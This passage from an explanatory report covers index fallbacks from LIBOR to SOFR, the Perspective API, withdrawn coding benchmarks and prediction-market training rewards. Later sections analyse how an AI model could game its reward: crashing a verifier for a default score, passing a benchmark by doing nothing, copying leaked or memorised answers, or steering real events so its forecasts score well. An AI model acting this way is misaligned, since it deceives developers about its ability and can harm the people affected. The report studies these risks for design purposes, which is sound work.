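Each *r* is a published overnight rate, *d* is the number of days it covers, and *D* is the total number of days. If SOFR stays at 5% for 90 days, the result is about 5.03%.

The second adjustment is for risk. LIBOR included compensation for the chance that a bank would fail to repay. SOFR includes almost none, since the lender holds government bonds as security. Replacing LIBOR with SOFR without an adjustment would have permanently lowered borrowers' interest payments. In *Adjustment spread for use in certain LIBOR bond fallbacks* (2020), the bond market trade body ICMA describes the spread's purpose as preserving the economics of the original note.

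ISDA set each spread at the median difference between LIBOR and the compounded new rate over the previous five years. The spread for three-month dollar LIBOR is 0.26161 percentage points, according to ISDA figures reproduced in MathWorks' *Compute LIBOR Fallback*. If SOFR holds steady at 5%, compounding it and adding the spread gives a replacement rate of about 5.29%.

A median is hard to distort. If five daily differences are 0.10, 0.15, 0.26, 0.30 and 1.20, the median is 0.26, while the average is 0.40 because of the 1.20. The dollar spreads became final on 5 March 2021, the day of the FCA's announcement and more than two years before the main dollar rates ended, so nobody could change them by influencing LIBOR in its last months. SOFR had only existed since April 2018, so for the earlier part of the five years the calculation used trial values published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New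 York.

The parties also did not control the trigger. Under ISDA's definitions, the fallback is triggered when the administrator, or an official body such as its regulator, publicly states that the index will end with no successor administrator. For LIBOR, the regulator could also trigger it by declaring that the rate no longer represented its market. The statement fixes the spread, but the new rate applies only once the index ends or becomes unrepresentative.

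The spread is fixed. If a future crisis raised doubts about banks, LIBOR would have risen well above SOFR, but contracts on the fallback will still add 0.26161 percentage points to SOFR. A bank that used LIBOR loans to cover its own rising borrowing costs has lost that protection. The fallback removed most of the gain or loss expected on the day of the switch, but created some new basis risk afterwards.

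#### The LIBOR Act

Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in March 2022 to deal with contracts that lacked a usable fallback. It sorts contracts under US law into three groups:

- A contract that names a specific replacement, unconnected to LIBOR, keeps it.
- A contract that has no fallback, or only a poll of banks or an old LIBOR value, moves to a SOFR-based rate that the Federal Reserve selects, plus a spread. The Act makes the old fallback void.
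- A contract that lets a particular person choose the replacement leaves the choice to that person. If the person doesn't choose in time, the Federal Reserve's rate applies.

The last group shows the weakness of an expert decision. ARRC notes that the person who chooses the rate might be the bond's issuer, who pays the interest and would like it to be low. The Act doesn't forbid a self-interested choice, but it protects the person from being sued over the choice only if they pick the Federal Reserve's rate. This mildly discourages self-dealing.

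For contracts under foreign law, the FCA ordered the administrator to keep publishing one-, three- and six-month dollar LIBOR by a "synthetic" method until 30 September 2024, according to Brattle's *Understanding IBOR Benchmark Fallbacks*. The FCA said the synthetic rates no longer represented the market that LIBOR was meant to measure. A program that checked only whether a LIBOR value had appeared that day would not have detected the change.

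### Ordered sources in war-map contracts

Polymarket, a prediction market, uses an ordered list of sources. Its traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, reproduces the terms of a contract on whether Russia would capture all of the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by 30 November 2025. About 600 traders took part, and the trading volume was $317,000.

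The contract settles on "Yes" if the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) shades the whole municipality red on its online map. If the ISW map is unavailable, Polymarket may use DeepStateMap, another map of the front line. If both are permanently unavailable, it may use a consensus of credible reporting. Temporary glitches or errors in the map don't count. An accurate "Yes" stays final even if Ukraine later recaptures the municipality and the map changes again.

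Fixing the order in advance stops traders from arguing for whichever source suits them. But the contract doesn't adjust for differences between the two maps, whereas ISDA did adjust for the difference between LIBOR and SOFR. Suppose traders think there is a 10% chance that ISW will shade the town red in time, and a 60% chance that DeepStateMap will. A "Yes" share is then worth 10 cents under the first map and 60 cents under the second, so someone with 10,000 "Yes" shares would gain about $5,000 if an ISW outage switched the contract to DeepStateMap.

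A spread can't solve this, because the answer is only yes or no. Polymarket could instead require both maps to agree, or extend the deadline until the first map returns. The contract's wording is also open to dispute, because it provides only that the backup sources "may" be used and gives no test for telling an error from a genuine update. The lack of a test matters if someone deliberately edits the map, as happened to ISW's.

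### Perspective API

AI researchers have often tied their results to an outside score with no fallback. Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. The score comes from a trained model, but it works as an external index for everyone outside Google. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29.

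Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded insults change. But users couldn't ask for an earlier version, and Jigsaw warned that it couldn't announce every update. So the same sentence could get a different score a year later, with no sign that the index had changed.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023, they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings that researchers use to provoke toxic output. The published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of openings above the 0.5 toxicity threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%. (The paper gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.) About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

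They then rescored the answers of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University that was only about six months old and used Perspective for its toxicity ranking. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place as its toxic share fell from 0.107 to 0.090, although its answers were the same. A safety rule with a limit of 0.10 would have rejected the model on the old scores and approved it on the new ones.

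The least toxic models hardly moved in the table, so readers interested only in the top would have been misled very little. Comparing new work with old was riskier, because the newer version usually gave lower scores and so made a model tested later look less toxic than an identical model tested earlier. Papers on reducing toxicity often copied rival methods' scores from earlier papers, so a new method could look like an improvement merely because it was tested later.

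Pozzobon and colleagues suggested that the administrator of a benchmark keep a fixed set of texts and score it again whenever a new model joins, which takes little effort. If the scores have changed, the index has changed, and the administrator must rescore all the earlier models. If an earlier model's answers are no longer available, the administrator should mark its result as out of date or drop it from the table. They also asked researchers to publish the date of scoring and the models' full answers, because nobody can repeat the measurement without them.

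That repair depends on the service still running. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will operate until 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, no one will be able to score a new model on the old scale or check an old result.

Hartmann and colleagues have preserved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets in a published archive. They recommend using the archive only for historical comparison. For new work they prefer human labels where possible, or classifiers that anyone can download and keep in a fixed version. Researchers who use a language model as the judge should disclose its settings and instructions.

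A new classifier could also score the archived texts to show how its scale differs from Perspective's, which would do some of what five years of overlapping rates did for LIBOR. A single spread would probably be a poor adjustment, though, because Perspective's errors depend so much on the text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A replacement that scored both languages properly would need a large correction for Hindi and almost none for English.

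Perspective has no obvious replacement. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own data and covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it offers a "latest" model that OpenAI can change, which recreates the original problem. Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier with both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures and where that measure stops applying.

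In the longer term, they propose that researchers run such an index themselves, with published versions, open training data, independent audits, and funding from several institutions so that no single one can end it by leaving. They cite Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, as evidence that an index can survive its founder's departure. They don't estimate the cost of their proposal, and admit that nobody has found a durable way to fund such an index.

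### Two coding benchmarks lose their sponsor

A benchmark can also lose its standing while its scores are still available. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. A model reads a description of a software fault and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after paying engineers to remove faulty problems from an earlier version, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

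OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. All the leading models OpenAI tested could also reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions, evidently because they had seen them in training.

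Bad tests lower the score, while memorised answers raise it. About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so a model that could pass none of those would score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. At that level, a gain of a point or two could easily come from remembering what a flawed test required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder set of tasks built in much the same way from the histories of software projects. Within months it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best result on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, judged 200 of the tasks broken, while a panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

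A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but by the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes must have come from tasks that the review had rejected. Some of these tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix would pass. Others may have rewarded copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after catching some models taking solutions from the projects' change records. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Its author says the benchmark's maintainers never replied to his report.

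Both withdrawals interrupted the record of progress. A model's score on one test is a poor guide to what it would have scored on the other, so a laboratory that switches tests can no longer plot its old and new models on the same line. Running the same models on both tests would give a rough conversion, but a less accurate one than ISDA's, because models differ in how many answers they have memorised from each test.

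Correcting a benchmark disrupts score comparisons less than abandoning it. Suppose a model solved 300 of 500 problems, and the administrator then removes 82 flawed ones, of which the model had solved 10. Its score rises from 60% to 69.4% (290 of 418), although the model hasn't changed. Comparing this with a rival's uncorrected score would be misleading. The administrator can prevent that by giving each edition a version number and rescoring saved answers. In EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used program for running AI tests, contributors already raise a task's version number whenever a change would affect its results.

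Retiring a benchmark is a more serious problem when a safety rule depends on it. OpenAI says that tracking coding ability is part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its safeguards against severe risks. Suppose a developer's policy requires stricter safeguards above a certain score, and the developer stops reporting that score. If the last reported score was below the threshold, a fallback rule that reuses it will keep the developer below the threshold indefinitely. The developer then benefits from the missing score, so the policy should name a replacement test in advance, or treat the threshold as crossed until someone has run one. Nothing suggests that OpenAI dropped either test to avoid stricter safeguards, and its published audits give good grounds for dropping them.

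### When a grader returns an error

Missing values also occur in AI training. A verifier, the program that accepts or rejects a model's answer, may crash, time out or receive an empty file. Its programmer has to decide what score to return in these cases, and may do so in a single line of code that nobody checks later.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an error earns a default score *d*. A model with a probability *p* of answering correctly does better by causing an error whenever *d* is greater than *p*. If the default is a pass (*d* = 1), crashing the verifier is the best strategy on every problem the model isn't certain to solve. If the default is 0.5, it is the best strategy on every problem the model has less than a 50% chance of solving. Even a default of 0 can reward crashing if wrong answers are penalized. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns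 −1, the average reward for trying is 2*p* − 1, so crashing earns more whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

An empty answer can also pass without any error. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer-service work and grades them largely by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. Some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, and in those tasks the database should stay unchanged. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. A grader could distinguish a correct refusal from silence by requiring the agent to explain the refusal to the customer.

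Toxicity scores have a similar gap, since unscored text can't count against the model. Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each text, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, and its documentation didn't mention the limit. A model trained to lower this score could have learned to keep only those characters polite.

Leaving unscored items out of the average can reward a model for crashing the verifier. A model that gets 6 of 10 tasks right scores 60%, but if it crashes the verifier on the other 4 and the developer drops them, it scores 100%. The safest default is to give each unscored item the lowest score a completed answer could receive. This is harsh when the developer's own machines caused the failure, and the random low scores also make training noisier. The developer can reduce both problems by rerunning the answer on a clean machine and giving the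 lowest score only if the verifier fails again.

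## Market prices and resolved events as training rewards for forecasting models

A language model trained to forecast events is the clearest case of an AI system trained on an external index. Polymarket and other prediction markets publish two numbers, and a developer can reward the model for forecasts close to either one. The first is the current price of a "Yes" share, where 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. The second is the outcome, published once the question is resolved, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

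The usual link rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If the model gives a probability *p* and the outcome is *y*, then

reward = −(*p* − *y*)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident wrong one scores −1, and an answer of 50% always scores −0.25. Published results usually leave out the minus sign, so lower published scores are better. If the forecaster answers *p* and the event's true chance is *q*, the average reward is −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*). A forecaster who can't affect the event can only improve the first term, and does best by answering *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

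### One training step

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, or a variant of it. A single step goes like this:

1. The developer picks a question that has already resolved, chooses an earlier date, and gives the model news from before that date.
2. The model writes several answers, each ending in a probability.
3. A program extracts the probabilities and computes the rewards.
4. The algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely in future, and the others less likely.

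Suppose the true chance was 0.7 and the model wrote four answers.

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

This step pushes the model hardest towards 0.9 if the event happens and towards 0.5 if it doesn't, although 0.7 was the correct forecast in both cases. The correct forecast scores best only on average, over many questions.

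Standard GRPO can distort even the average push. After subtracting the group's mean reward, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the table, that deviation is about 0.09 if the event happens and 0.21 if it doesn't, so the division gives the surprising outcome less weight relative to the expected one. The strongest average push now goes to 0.9, as if the event's chance were about 85%. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for questions with any number of possible answers. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right.

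*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or mixed Chinese with English. Penalties made such text less common but did not eliminate it.

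So a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest probabilities once a training algorithm has processed the rewards. The choice of proper rule also matters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models with five proper rules and found that patterns of error differed more than overall accuracy did.

### Rewarding the outcome or the price

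Suppose again that the true chance is 0.7, but the market price is 0.6. An outcome reward favours a forecast of 0.7, which receives −0.21 on average, against −0.22 for a forecast of 0.6. That 0.01 advantage is small compared with the variation due to chance, since the 0.7 forecast receives −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. A developer would need about 340 independent questions of this kind for the average advantage to be twice its standard error.

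When a market wrongly prices an event at 0.6, a model rewarded with −(*p* − 0.6)² for a forecast *p* quickly learns to answer 0.6. The reward has no noise from the event's outcome, since a forecast of 0.6 always earns 0 and a forecast of 0.7 always earns −0.01. The market's error is a form of basis risk, and more training on prices won't remove it.

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest choosing between market prices and resolved outcomes according to how many similar questions the training data contain. If the market price is always ten percentage points too low, the average outcome becomes a better estimate of the probability after about 21 similar questions. Presidential elections are too rare to reach that number, so the price is probably the better reward for them. Outcomes could soon become the better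 reward for daily questions about the weather or a share price.

A reward can also combine the market price with the outcome. Lee and colleagues describe a method from an earlier forecasting study that accepts any answer within 15 percentage points of the price, on the side of the outcome. If the market price is 60% and the event happens, answers from 60% to 75% count as correct. Another option is to reward forecasts based on the outcome but subtract a penalty for differing from the price, with a smaller penalty where few people trade.

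Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the noise matters by using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one set of runs, he rewarded a small model for closeness to the true answer. In another, he treated the true answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100 rather than 0, and rewarded closeness to the number drawn. After 512 examples, the model gave the exact answer about 75% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for the format of its answer managed about 67.5%, so training on the random outcomes gave no improvement over rewarding format alone.

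This probably overstates the case against outcomes. Only 512 examples is very few for such a noisy signal, and Levy's algorithm included the division by the standard deviation. In a note added in October 2026, he writes that this weakens his outcome-based results.

### What the trained models achieved

For his main experiment, Levy trained models on the current prices of the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions. Each question came with a short news summary written by another AI system. He scored forecasts by cross-entropy, another proper rule, on which higher is better. After training, his models averaged between −0.42 and −0.31, while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 on the same material. Because the score measured closeness to the market price, the result shows that small models can learn to imitate a market, but it can't show that they would beat one.

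When Levy instead trained models on outcomes, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, they settled on answering 50% to every question. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had more success with outcomes, training a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 (combining seven forecasts per question), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Polymarket's price was more accurate than both models, with a score of 0.151.

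A model can be less accurate than the market overall and still spot some of the market's mistakes. In a simulation that traded one share on every question and added one cent per trade for costs, the same model made $52 and o1 made $39.

Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for evidence as well as to forecast. They asked about each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, the model improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when trained on only one date per event. To find the source of the gain, they gave the same articles to the trained and untrained models. Better use of the evidence improved the score by about 0.06, and better searching by only 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model still did worse than the market.

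In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search, and they report that it beat every leading model they tested. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference too small to mean much. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The questions were hard, because the team had left out any on which the market was already nearly certain, but the market price scored 0.189. Training more clearly improved the model's stated probabilities, which matched actual frequencies better than before.

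Share prices offer far more outcomes than prediction markets do. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, rewarded models according to the later returns of large American companies. Their rule gives no points for a forecast in the wrong direction and up to 100 points for one in the right direction, with more points the closer it is to the size of the actual move. Under this rule, forecasting the average expected return doesn't always maximize a model's expected score. If a share is equally likely to rise or fall by 5%, the average return is 0, but a forecast of 0 scores no points, while a forecast of +5% scores 50 points on average.

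The rule therefore rewards forecasts of bigger moves, and training led the models to make them. The larger model's typical forecast grew from 0.18 to 0.86 times the size of the actual move, and its score rose from 27.4 to 54.7. Bigger forecasts can't explain all of the improvement, because multiplying the smaller model's original forecasts by the best constant recovered only about a third of that model's gain. The choice of test questions is a bigger concern. Guo and colleagues kept only cases where the evidence available at the time supported the move that later occurred. In the final test period, they kept 130 of 412 cases. When they restored the rest, the larger model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2, and the smaller model did worse than a simple rule based on recent price trends.

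A proper score can also stop rewarding honest forecasts when developers care only about who comes first. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores −0.25 on each. A gambler who treats one side's victory as certain scores 0 or −1 per question, for an average of −0.5, but beats all the honest forecasters half the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends testing over several separate periods, since such a gambler is unlikely to keep winning. It finds no clear evidence that current models gamble like this, partly because their answers aren't consistent enough.

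#### Missing prices and missing forecasts

Researchers mostly deal with missing prices by choosing questions that have them. Afifi and colleagues required at least $5,000 of trading, and Turtel, Franklin and colleagues dropped test questions with no trading. Lee and colleagues propose using the price reward where a market exists and training on the outcome alone elsewhere. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the collection of questions and dated news that Ye and colleagues used, compares a model with the market only on questions for which it has a market price.

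The model may also fail to give a forecast. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues gave unreadable answers a training reward of −1, the worst possible. Afifi and colleagues used 1 − (*p* − *y*)² as the reward and gave 0.55 for no answer. Answering 50% always earns 0.75 under that rule, so a model can always earn more by doing that than by not answering. Their model submitted a forecast 79% of the time before training and nearly always afterward.

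### Keeping the answer out of reach

Training on past events is quick because the developer doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But the answers are already online, and a model that finds one can earn a near-perfect reward without forecasting anything. Training would then reinforce searching for published answers, which is useless for forecasting events that haven't happened yet.

Developers often try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this approach on 393 resolved questions. They asked Google only for pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%.

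The leaks occurred in several ways. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, included updates through 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar linking to news of a missile launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also leak information. A timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war shows that none had broken out by 2024.

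El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions chosen because their answers had leaked. Its Brier score was 0.108 with the most revealing pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.244 with no pages, so almost all the benefit of searching came from the leaks. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions. The same model also judged the leaks, although its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human reviewers.

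A model may also have learned the answer in its original training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that instructing a model to ignore later events doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. It proposes checking the date of each claim in the model's reasoning and having the model rewrite any answer that relies on later facts. Ye et al. and Afifi et al. avoid the problem more simply by using only events that happened after the model's release.

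The way questions are selected can also give away answers. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" These can only have resolved if the event has already happened, so the answer is always yes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues restricted their test to questions whose original closing date had passed. They also used OpenAI's o3 to check the news articles for later information and dropped the affected questions.

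For search during training, the safest option is a frozen archive. Ye and colleagues let their model search only a stored collection of dated news, which can't change after the event. Afifi and colleagues used live search with a list of blocked sites, a date check, and an AI judge that examined every result. Such filters can also remove useful evidence. In one of Afifi and colleagues' published examples, the filter rejected both pages the model tried to open. Searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, which they interpret as a sign of discipline, but the model may partly have learned that searching often returned nothing.

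If the reward depends on outcomes, the market price must also be hidden from the model. When Afifi and colleagues let models see the price, all of them moved towards the market's forecast and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the leading models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, a larger change than any from training. If the reward depends on the price, a model that can see the price already has the answer. Levy found the exact price or a close figure in 8 of his 1,024 news summaries, too few to explain his models' lead over Claude.

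### When a forecaster gains by changing the event

A developer could avoid most leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet, because nobody can look up the outcomes. The remaining risk is that someone might be able to affect the events themselves.

*Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for when an agent can have an incentive to control the index. The test uses a diagram of the situation, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The incentive can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the index, to its reward.

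| Set-up | Does a path run through the index? |
|---|---|
| The event was over before the model made its forecast | No |
| The developer recorded the market price before the forecast | No |
| The event lies ahead, and people act on the forecast | Yes |
| The event lies ahead, and the model can send messages or spend money | Yes |
| The developer records the price after the model has traded | Yes |

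The test shows only where an incentive is possible. The strength of the incentive depends on the reward and on what the model can do. If the reward is the negative Brier score, a model that honestly forecasts an event with a 0.7 chance receives −0.21 on average. If it can make the event certain and then forecast 1, it receives 0. It could also receive 0 by preventing the event and forecasting 0, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer the outcome that is better for other people. Even with partial control, raising the chance to 0.9 and forecasting 0.9 would improve its average reward to −0.09.

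A forecaster without any tools can still affect an event if people believe its forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability *p* of failure frightens depositors and adds 0.8 × *p* to that chance.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | −0.10 |

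The only accurate forecast is 50%, but it earns the lowest reward. The forecaster gets a higher reward by calming everyone or by starting a panic, and the Brier score is the same for both.

This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a stable model, which best fits the data that its own use produces, from an optimal one, which has the lowest error once its effect on the data is included. The paper shows that repeated retraining on fresh data leads to a stable model if the world responds weakly enough to the predictions. In the bank example, a developer who starts with a forecast of 20% will observe failures 26% of the time, publish 26%, observe about 31%, and settle at 50%. The forecasts are then accurate, but the bank is five times as likely to fail as it was without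 them. Training that tries different published forecasts and reinforces those that earn the most reward would instead move towards 0% or 100%.

Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast very close to an accurate one if the forecaster's influence is limited. It also proves that no rule can do this in general for questions with more than two answers.

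#### The counterfactual oracle

*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle" that answers every question, but a random draw occasionally seals an answer so that nobody reads it before the event. The developer scores only the sealed answers. When people do read an answer, the oracle receives a fixed reward whatever happens. It therefore gains nothing from how readers react, and does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

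If the draw seals 1% of answers, a developer who asks 10,000 questions gets only 100 rewards to train on and can't use those 100 answers. The oracle also estimates the chance of an event if nobody reads its answer, while readers care about the chance once they have read it. In the bank example, its answer would be 10%, but the chance of failure would rise to 18% once depositors read that. Sealing an answer only prevents it from influencing the event through its readers. An oracle that can also send emails or place trades could still change the event, so the developer has to remove those abilities and make sure the oracle doesn't act to raise its rewards on later questions.

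Training on past events gives much the same protection as sealing forecasts, because the forecast comes too late to affect the outcome. However, the answers may leak to the model. A frozen archive reduces that risk, so it is a better choice than live questions for most training. The protection ends when people start using the trained model to make decisions.

None of these training studies reports a forecaster that changed an event to improve its score. The models could not have earned a reward that way, because the outcomes were already fixed or the developer had recorded the prices beforehand. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions as an unsolved problem, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), calls for methods to handle feedback between forecasts and events. The evidence that people will act on this incentive is much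 stronger, because traders have already tampered with the data that settle their bets.

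## Tampering with the measurements behind an index

People with a stake in an index may be able to falsify its data before the administrator publishes a result, by tampering with a gauge, altering a map file or influencing a colleague who submits figures. This can happen even when the administrator is independent. A national weather agency has no money on tomorrow's temperature, but someone who has bet on its readings may still be able to tamper with them.

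### Instruments within reach

The US Department of Agriculture funds crop insurance that pays farmers when their area gets less rain than usual. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration owned some of the rain gauges in southeastern Colorado, and its National Weather Service operated them. Neither agency gained from a dry reading, but the farmers did, and they could reach the gauges.

Between July 2016 and June 2017, two farmers and others covered some rain gauges with farm equipment and damaged others, so the records showed less rain than had fallen. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, reports that both farmers pleaded guilty. One received two months in prison and the other six, and together they had to pay $3.1 million in restitution. They agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims,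 without admitting liability beyond their guilty pleas. Restitution normally repays a victim's loss, so $3.1 million is probably the best public estimate of what the false readings cost the insurance programmes.

A whistleblower had sued the two men in 2020 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. He died before the case ended, and his estate will receive about $500,000. The prosecutors didn't explain how anyone first noticed the tampering, and they announced no change to the gauges or the insurance. The two men were sentenced more than six years after the last false reading.

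In Paris, observers noticed a suspicious temperature reading within hours. Polymarket offered contracts on the city's highest temperature each day and, according to Euronews (2026), settled them using a single sensor near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport. Météo-France, the national weather agency, runs the sensor. On 6 April 2026, its reading jumped by about 4°C at around 7 p.m. On 15 April, the reading fell from an afternoon high of 18.8°C to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. Each spike set the official high for its day. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that bettors wagered about $1.4 million in total on the two days, with more than twice the usual volume on each.

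An evening spike is especially valuable to a gambler because the day's high is normally settled by then, so a bet on any other result costs almost nothing. One trader bought such shares shortly before the second spike and made 180 times the stake, according to a Bubblemaps analysis described in Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). The Straits Times found that one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's high. If this was the same person, the stake was about $120. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) cites the French broadcaster BFMTV for winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second.

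Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first spike to Météo-France that evening. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company, had also received an automatic alert. He was monitoring the station because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out on its readings, and this in effect helped protect the index's other users. No neighbouring station had recorded anything similar. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* reports that people on Infoclimat's forum at first considered innocent explanations such as user error, and focused on the bets only after the second spike.

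Météo-France then inspected the station and complained to the airport police. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings about one of its instruments and on the sensor data. This evidence makes tampering likely, but nobody has publicly established who did it or how. The theory that someone used a hair dryer started as online speculation.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. Prosecutors don't appear to have announced an arrest or a charge by early October 2026. In France, interfering with an automated data system is punishable by up to seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

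Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to a sensor at Le Bourget, another airport near the city, on 19 April. Ta Nea reports that the company made no public announcement and did not reverse the payouts. ANJ had French internet providers block the site on 16 July for promoting unlicensed gambling, and cited the weather bets as apparently rigged. Polymarket (2026) replied that it had already barred trading from France and was talking to the cybercrime unit. It filed a legal challenge to the block in August.

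The false readings could also have harmed people other than the losing bettors. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same station's readings to plan take-offs and landings, so a false temperature could be dangerous.

### Editors and staff

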